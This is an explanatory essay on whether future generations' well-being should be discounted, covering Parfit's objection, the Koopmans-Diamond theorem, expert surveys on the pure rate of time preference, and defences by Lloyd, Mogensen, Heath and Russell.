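Another difficulty is that total well-being may be infinite if humanity lasts for ever and we count every generation equally. A future in which everyone has a well-being of 2 is clearly better than one in which everyone has 1, but we can't tell this from the totals, because both are infinite. If good and bad generations alternate for ever, the running total can keep rising and falling without approaching any value.

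The economists Tjalling Koopmans (1960) and Peter Diamond (1965) showed that the problem goes beyond simple addition. A ranking of every possible endless series of generations should be sensitive, meaning that helping one generation and harming none is always an improvement. It should also be continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in a series don't cause jumps in its value. Koopmans and Diamond found that no complete and consistent ranking can have both properties and treat all generations equally.

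A simple case shows the conflict. Suppose the first generation has one unit of well-being and every later generation has zero. Equal treatment means that the future would be just as good if the second generation had the unit instead, or the millionth. Sensitivity means that each of these futures is better than an empty one, in which every generation has zero. But the later the unit comes, the longer the future matches the empty one. One standard version of continuity therefore requires its value to approach that of the empty future, which is impossible if moving the unit makes no difference. Discounting avoids the conflict by making the unit count for less each time it moves to a later generation.

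Arrow called this a "crushing answer" to those who want δ to be zero, and restated it as a problem about saving. In his example, only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up produces a small return for every later generation, forever. Without discounting, an infinite number of small gains outweighs any finite loss, so if the first generation invests less than its entire income, it should invest more.

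The theorem is weaker than that phrase suggests. It applies to a ranking of every conceivable series, and Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that Ramsey had already found cases in which a best plan exists without discounting. They add that Koopmans was mainly studying a single consumer, and that Diamond later argued against using the results to decide whether to discount later generations. The theorem also doesn't determine how large δ should be. And if everything else stays the same, we can compare one death now with a billion deaths in 500 years without totalling the rest of history.

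Chichilnisky and colleagues keep equal treatment and still get a finite total by weighting each generation's well-being by the probability that the generation will exist. They derive this method, called extinction discounting, from a thought experiment in which an impartial judge doesn't know which person they will be. The judge has the same chance of being any given person, provided that person's generation comes into existence.

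The total is finite if each person's well-being lies between fixed limits and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. For example, it is finite for a constant population that faces Stern's extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. If the population instead grew by 0.2 percent a year, growth would outpace the risk and the total would diverge. The total would also diverge if the population were steady but the risk fell so quickly that humanity had some chance of lasting forever.

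So the solution relies on facts about the universe. Chichilnisky and colleagues cite the brightening of the sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts as reasons to think extinction will come eventually. They may well be right, but anyone who gives even a small probability to an endless future still faces an infinite expected total.

### How many economists disagree with Parfit?

Arrow's 1 percent rate is much closer to zero than to 5 percent. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes scepticism about pure time preference as the traditional view in economics, and the reliance on people's own time preferences as fairly recent.

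For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts, chosen for their publications on social discounting in leading economics journals. The experts gave separate figures for δ and the other parts of the discount rate. The average δ was 1.1 percent, but a few high answers pulled it up. The median was 0.5 percent and the most common answer was zero. The median for the whole discount rate was 2 percent, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable.

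For most of the experts who gave a positive δ, Parfit's argument therefore applies only over thousands of years. It may not apply to some of them at all, since economists often include the risk of extinction in δ. HM Treasury cites other work by Freeman, Groom and Michael Spackman that puts plausible values of δ between zero and 1 percent.

The same four researchers later surveyed philosophers. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), they report that the two groups recommend similar overall discount rates but reason differently about the components. Agreement on the overall rate therefore does not show that they agree about δ. For the 2026 British review, Freeman and Groom again asked academics for their views on discounting, CETEx notes. They then advised the Treasury to keep δ at 0.5 percent.

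Millner and Heal doubt that argument will ever settle the ethical disagreement and look for ways to combine the different views. All the methods they review produce very low riskless rates for the distant future, because the lowest rate dominates the average over long periods, as in Ord's argument about uncertain extinction risk. If a planner gives equal credence to a δ of zero and a δ of 1 percent, and averages the weights the two rates imply, a death 2,000 years away still counts for just over half of a death today, and one death today never outweighs two at any later date.

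## Can a preference for nearer people survive the argument?

Parfit's argument works against a discount factor that keeps falling towards zero, but not against one that levels off. Suppose a death t years away has the weight

D(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95^t

A death today then has a weight of 1, a death in 20 years about 0.42, and a death in 500 years just over 0.1. Because the weight always stays above 0.1, ten later deaths always count for more than one death today. Someone who uses this formula strongly prefers nearer people but never has to accept that one death now outweighs a billion later.

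Making the weight fall more slowly isn't enough. With a weight of 1/(1 + 0.05t), a form of hyperbolic discounting, one death today still outweighs a billion deaths more than about 20 billion years from now. The floor also has to be reasonably high. If it were one in two billion, Parfit's conclusion would still follow.

### The price of a floor

A planner who uses D(t) will sometimes reverse a decision merely because time has passed. Suppose the planner can save either five people now or seven in ten years. The five count for 5.0 and the seven for about 4.5, so the planner saves the five. Fifty years earlier, the same choice was between five people in 50 years and seven in 60. The five then counted for 0.85 and the seven for 0.99, so the planner would have chosen the seven.

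The switch comes about 25 years before the first date, though nobody has learned anything new. Far in advance, all the weights are close to the floor, so ten years' delay makes little difference and the larger number outweighs the smaller. As the dates approach, the delay matters more. Exponential discounting is the only kind of discounting by delay that never produces such reversals, because each extra year reduces the weight by the same proportion. Anyone who discounts by delay must therefore accept either occasional reversals or Parfit's result.

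A planner could avoid the reversals by permanently fixing a weight for each calendar year. But then people in 2100 would still have to give 2026 more weight than their own year.

### Lloyd's bunker

In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) accepts the reversals and defends the view that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save. His main example is a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missiles. One will kill all 5,000 residents of a town in five days, and the other will kill all 6,000 residents of another town in seventy years. She can deactivate only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should deactivate the first.

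That answer requires very little time preference, since any constant rate above about 0.26 percent a year favours the smaller town. Lloyd also doubts that a weak imagination explains it, because 5,000 strangers today are no easier to picture than 6,000 strangers in seventy years, especially if we suppose that society hardly changes in between. He seems right, but there are other possible explanations. One is that most of the second town's residents don't exist yet. Another is that seventy years gives someone outside time to evacuate the town, which readers may find hard to ignore even when Lloyd asks them to hold everything else equal.

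Lloyd explains why nearness should matter by comparing it to friendship and family ties, which many philosophers believe create special obligations. Each of us has what he calls a region of moral concern, which is all the events we can still affect, given that causes can't work backwards or travel faster than light. The woman's region is almost the same as the one the first town's residents will have in five days. The second town's residents, in seventy years, won't be able to affect anything that happens before then. She therefore shares responsibilities with the first group that she doesn't share with the second, and Lloyd suggests that this strengthens her duty to save the first group. He thinks we also have a general duty to save anyone, which is why the weight never falls below a minimum.

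The theory has odd implications. An animal has no moral duties and therefore no region of moral concern, so its nearness in time can't strengthen our duties to it. The same is presumably true of a baby. Beard and Kaczmarek raise a different objection in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. If people alive today had owned slaves, they would share a duty to make reparations to those slaves that later generations could not share. It would be absurd if this potential shared guilt strengthened the slave owners' duties to one another.

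Beard and Kaczmarek prefer to defend time preference by pointing out that we can help people in the future, and so can everyone who lives between now and then, but nobody later can help us. They imagine injured miners in two shafts, A and B, with a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Miners in B can get help from either shaft, while miners in A depend on the people already there. A rescuer in A who can save only one person should therefore favour someone in A.

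This is plausible when later people will in fact help. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that they have no answer yet for cases in which we know later people won't help. If nobody in 500 years can detect or treat the radiation from our buried waste, the number of people who might have helped makes no difference to the victims.

Lloyd defends reversals with a story about a man who always does what he ought to. His wife is an archaeologist, and he sets up a charity to support a museum of her discoveries. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. Once he remarries, he will have a strong reason to spend the charity's money on cancer research, but today he has a reason to write a charter that prevents this. Lloyd concludes that a person's duties can change predictably without the person making any mistake.

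Unlike the husband, whose duties change because he has a new wife, the planner faces no change except the date. Lloyd can reply that the date matters because people's regions of moral concern overlap more when they live closer together in time, but this will satisfy only those who already accept that nearness in time is a relationship like marriage.

### Favouring our descendants

Kinship is a more familiar reason for partiality. Our children belong to the next generation and our grandchildren to the one after, and the family connection weakens from there. Parfit allowed that this might justify some discounting, within two limits. First, the weight we give later generations must stop falling at some point, because we owe some concern even to strangers and shouldn't give our own descendants less. Second, partiality to closer kin doesn't excuse inflicting grave harm on later people.

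Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, accepts the first limit and uses it to estimate the lowest weight we could give future people. At a constant discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, a person 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 of a person today. If descendants should never rank below living strangers, that weight is justified only if we care more about one of our own than about 1,710 strangers. Mogensen finds this excessive and suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500. At 1.5 percent a year, it would reach 1/500 after about 417 years.

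Lloyd thinks the floor may be lower. He finds it plausible that we have a stronger duty to save one person tomorrow than 500 people in a million years, and he applies this to a choice between charities. A malaria charity saves a life for about $3,500. On the most optimistic estimate he cites, reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology costs ten cents per year of life, or $7 for a seventy-year life, so $3,500 would secure 500 future lives. A floor somewhat below 1/500 would therefore favour the malaria charity. (At the other end of the same range of estimates, a future life costs $7,000, and the malaria charity wins without any discounting.)

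So even on views with a floor, one death now may outweigh hundreds of later ones. That is far fewer than a billion, but some people who reject Parfit's conclusion will reject this one too.

Mogensen doesn't think reversals are a serious problem for a society. If you believe it will rain and I believe it won't, neither of us is inconsistent. Earlier and later members of a society can also disagree without inconsistency, because they have different relatives to care about. This is a good answer for reversals over centuries. In the example above, however, the planner changes course within a few decades, when many of the same officials and voters may still be around. The same people could spend years preparing to rescue the seven and then abandon them.

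The appeal to kinship also covers only our own relatives. Someone in a rich country may have to choose between helping poor people abroad today and protecting those people's descendants from climate change. Both groups are strangers to the donor, so kinship gives no reason to discount the later one.

Mogensen's solution is to consider what all living people should do together. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two mothers can save two of them, but only by working together. They should save their own children, although neither mother has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Likewise, humanity as a whole may have a special reason to care about the next generation, since everyone born later will descend from people alive now. The mothers clearly have a joint task, but it is less clear that eight billion people do, and Mogensen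 leaves open who belongs to this "world community" and whether it is an agent.

Arrow appealed to a simpler kind of partiality, a permission to give our own interests extra weight. This could explain why we needn't make enormous sacrifices for posterity. But it only separates us from everyone else, so it gives us no reason to prefer people in 200 years to people in 500. It would imply a discount factor of 1 for ourselves and a single lower one for everybody later. We could also choose not to use the permission, as parents do when they put their children first. Mogensen thinks we must favour our nearer descendants to some extent, and may favour them much more.

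One objection is that such partiality doesn't belong in a formula for social welfare, because a father who rescues his own child needn't think that child's survival is better for the world than another's. Mogensen cites the philosopher J. Paul Kelleher, who replies that economists kept Ramsey's mathematics without necessarily keeping his utilitarianism. Their formula may rank outcomes from the standpoint of a particular society, with its own ties and responsibilities, rather than by how good they are impartially. If so, philosophers who call δ a mistake about value may have misread it. But this doesn't answer Parfit's further objection to what discounting implies about how badly we act.

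### Killing and failing to save

The woman in the bunker has to decide whom to rescue, but people who bury waste that leaks kill its victims, so Parfit's second limit applies to them.

Mogensen replies that relationships affect how wrong it is to harm someone. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one, but not if the one were their own child. Lloyd agrees that friendship strengthens both the duty to save and the duty not to harm. He adds that some people think nearness in time matters even more for killing than for saving. Someone with that view would be more willing to increase greenhouse gas emissions to relieve hunger today.

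The trolley case shows that killing someone close to us is especially bad, but that killing a stranger is still very bad. A mother may save her own child instead of five strangers, but she may not run over a stranger to get her child to hospital in time. If a tie that strong can't justify killing one person, our much weaker tie to our contemporaries can hardly justify killing many later people to prevent one death now. So a preference for nearer people is easier to defend in the bunker case than in Parfit's own example.

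Mogensen also points out that later victims may owe their existence to the policy that hurts them, which is why some philosophers deny that the policy harms them in the strict sense. He doesn't conclude that their suffering is unimportant, and Parfit only has to show that it matters.

### Keeping a constant rate

Lloyd says that no delay could make it right to save one person now instead of a billion later. He notes that the legal scholar Daniel Farber and the philosopher Joseph Heath might disagree.

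Heath defends pure time preference in climate policy partly because a planner who counts every date equally would always do better to wait, as in the Keeler-Cretin paradox, so nobody would ever enjoy the proceeds of investment. Heath also compares generations to local governments. We let a town council look after its own residents, even though we don't think people elsewhere matter less. Similarly, each generation might take responsibility mainly for itself and the next one or two, which it understands best and can help most efficiently.

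Lloyd cites a critique of Heath by Christian Tarsney, who doubts that discounting solves the first problem. Tarsney imagines a soul sent to hell by mistake and given a pass for one day in heaven. The pass doubles in length each day the soul waits to use it, so a soul that doesn't discount waits forever. A discount rate of 51 percent a day would persuade the soul to use the pass, but not if the pass tripled in length each day. A soul with a high discount rate would also accept one day in heaven followed by an eternity in hell. Whatever rate the soul adopts, Satan can find an offer that traps it.

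As for the town council, Tarsney replies that a cost-benefit analysis already accounts for the difficulty of helping distant people, so discounting would count it twice. Parfit made a similar point about uncertainty. Also, even if a government doesn't have to send famine relief abroad, it must still avoid causing a famine there.

### What do people say in surveys?

Lloyd's informal poll about the bunker is weak evidence of what most people think. Cropper, Aydede and Portney interviewed random samples of people about saving lives at different times. OMB and the Environmental Protection Agency were then arguing over whether to give later lives less weight. Respondents favoured saving lives earlier, but the yearly discount rate implied by their answers fell as the delay grew, as in the questionnaire that Arrow cites.

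*Measuring intergenerational time preference* (Frederick, 2003) tested whether such results depend on the question asked. Frederick surveyed 401 people with several versions of a questionnaire, and many versions showed no preference for present generations.

Lloyd reports that when Frederick asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64 percent called them equally bad. In another question, 80 percent preferred saving 100 lives in each of three generations to saving 300 in the present one and none later. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year.

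Frederick also offered a choice between two programmes:

| | Lives saved now | Lives saved in 25 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 55 | 105 | 160 |
| Programme B | 100 | 50 | 150 |

Fifty-four percent chose B, although it saves fewer people. Discounting favors B at any constant rate above about 0.8 percent a year.

Lloyd thinks these results support time preference on balance. People who call two deaths equally bad may still think we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. The 80 percent may have wanted to treat the generations equally, which is compatible with some preference for the nearer one. Both points are fair, but Frederick had doubts about the answers that favoured nearer people. Asking people to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later may suggest that they should discount the later ones. Respondents may also doubt that a programme will save anyone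 in 100 years.

Later studies that Lloyd cites suggest that impatience about one's own life is separate from impatience about public policy. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found in 2012 that people who were more impatient for themselves were less impatient about public policy. Michael Bechtel and colleagues found no correlation in 2019 between personal impatience and support for four policies with long-term benefits. They also warned that people may exaggerate their concern for the future to make a good impression. Lloyd reads a 2021 Finnish study by Henrik Christensen and Lauri Rapeli as further evidence that the public discounts the future.

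Even if most people do prefer nearer lives, we can't infer from their answers to questions about the next century whether they would apply the same discount rate over 2,000 years.

### Russell's problems for impartiality

In *Problems for Impartiality*, Russell (2022) defends discounting without appealing to special ties. He asks what follows if the future may have no end and equal harms to equally well-off people are equally bad whenever they occur.

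In his first case, a hazardous material threatens two planets. If we leave it alone, there is a 1/3 chance that it harms the first generation on both planets, a 2/9 chance that it harms the next two generations instead, a 4/27 chance that it harms the four after that, and so on without limit. If we bury it, it will harm only one planet, chosen at random, but later and for twice as many generations.

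In each possible case, the same number of people suffer whether or not we bury the material, so if it doesn't matter when they suffer, burying it can't make things better. Yet burying it lowers everyone's risk. The first generation's risk falls to zero, and every later generation's falls by a quarter, for example from 2/9 to 1/6. An impartial judge therefore has to give up one of two attractive principles. One is that a choice is better if it improves everyone's prospects. The other is that a choice isn't better if it is certain to turn out no better. Someone who discounts the future can keep both, because burying the material postpones the suffering and so makes it count for less.

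The second problem arises when each planet has its own material and decides for itself. Each planet, considered alone, does better to bury its material, because this lowers the chance of every bad outcome there. But if both planets do so, the same total number of people suffer. To avoid the contradiction, an impartial judge may have to consider what is happening to distant people whom the choice doesn't affect.

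Russell's third problem is a version of Pascal's wager. We can choose a utopia that is certain to last a trillion trillion years, or a gamble that will almost certainly bring misery but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of bringing a utopia that lasts forever. He argues that impartiality makes the gamble very hard to refuse. Discounting makes it easy to refuse, because at 1 percent a year even an endless utopia is worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years of it, so a tiny chance of one is worth almost nothing.

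Russell isn't sure that impartiality is false, or how seriously to take infinite futures. He suggests that the discount rate might be extremely small. At a millionth of one percent a year, one death now would outweigh a billion later deaths only if they were at least about two billion years away, and the victims of our nuclear waste would count almost as much as we do. This makes Parfit's conclusion much easier to accept, but it still follows for deaths far enough in the future.

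A floor would avoid that conclusion, but it wouldn't help with the wager. If every future year of utopia keeps at least a tenth of its value, an endless utopia is still infinitely valuable, and so is any chance of one.
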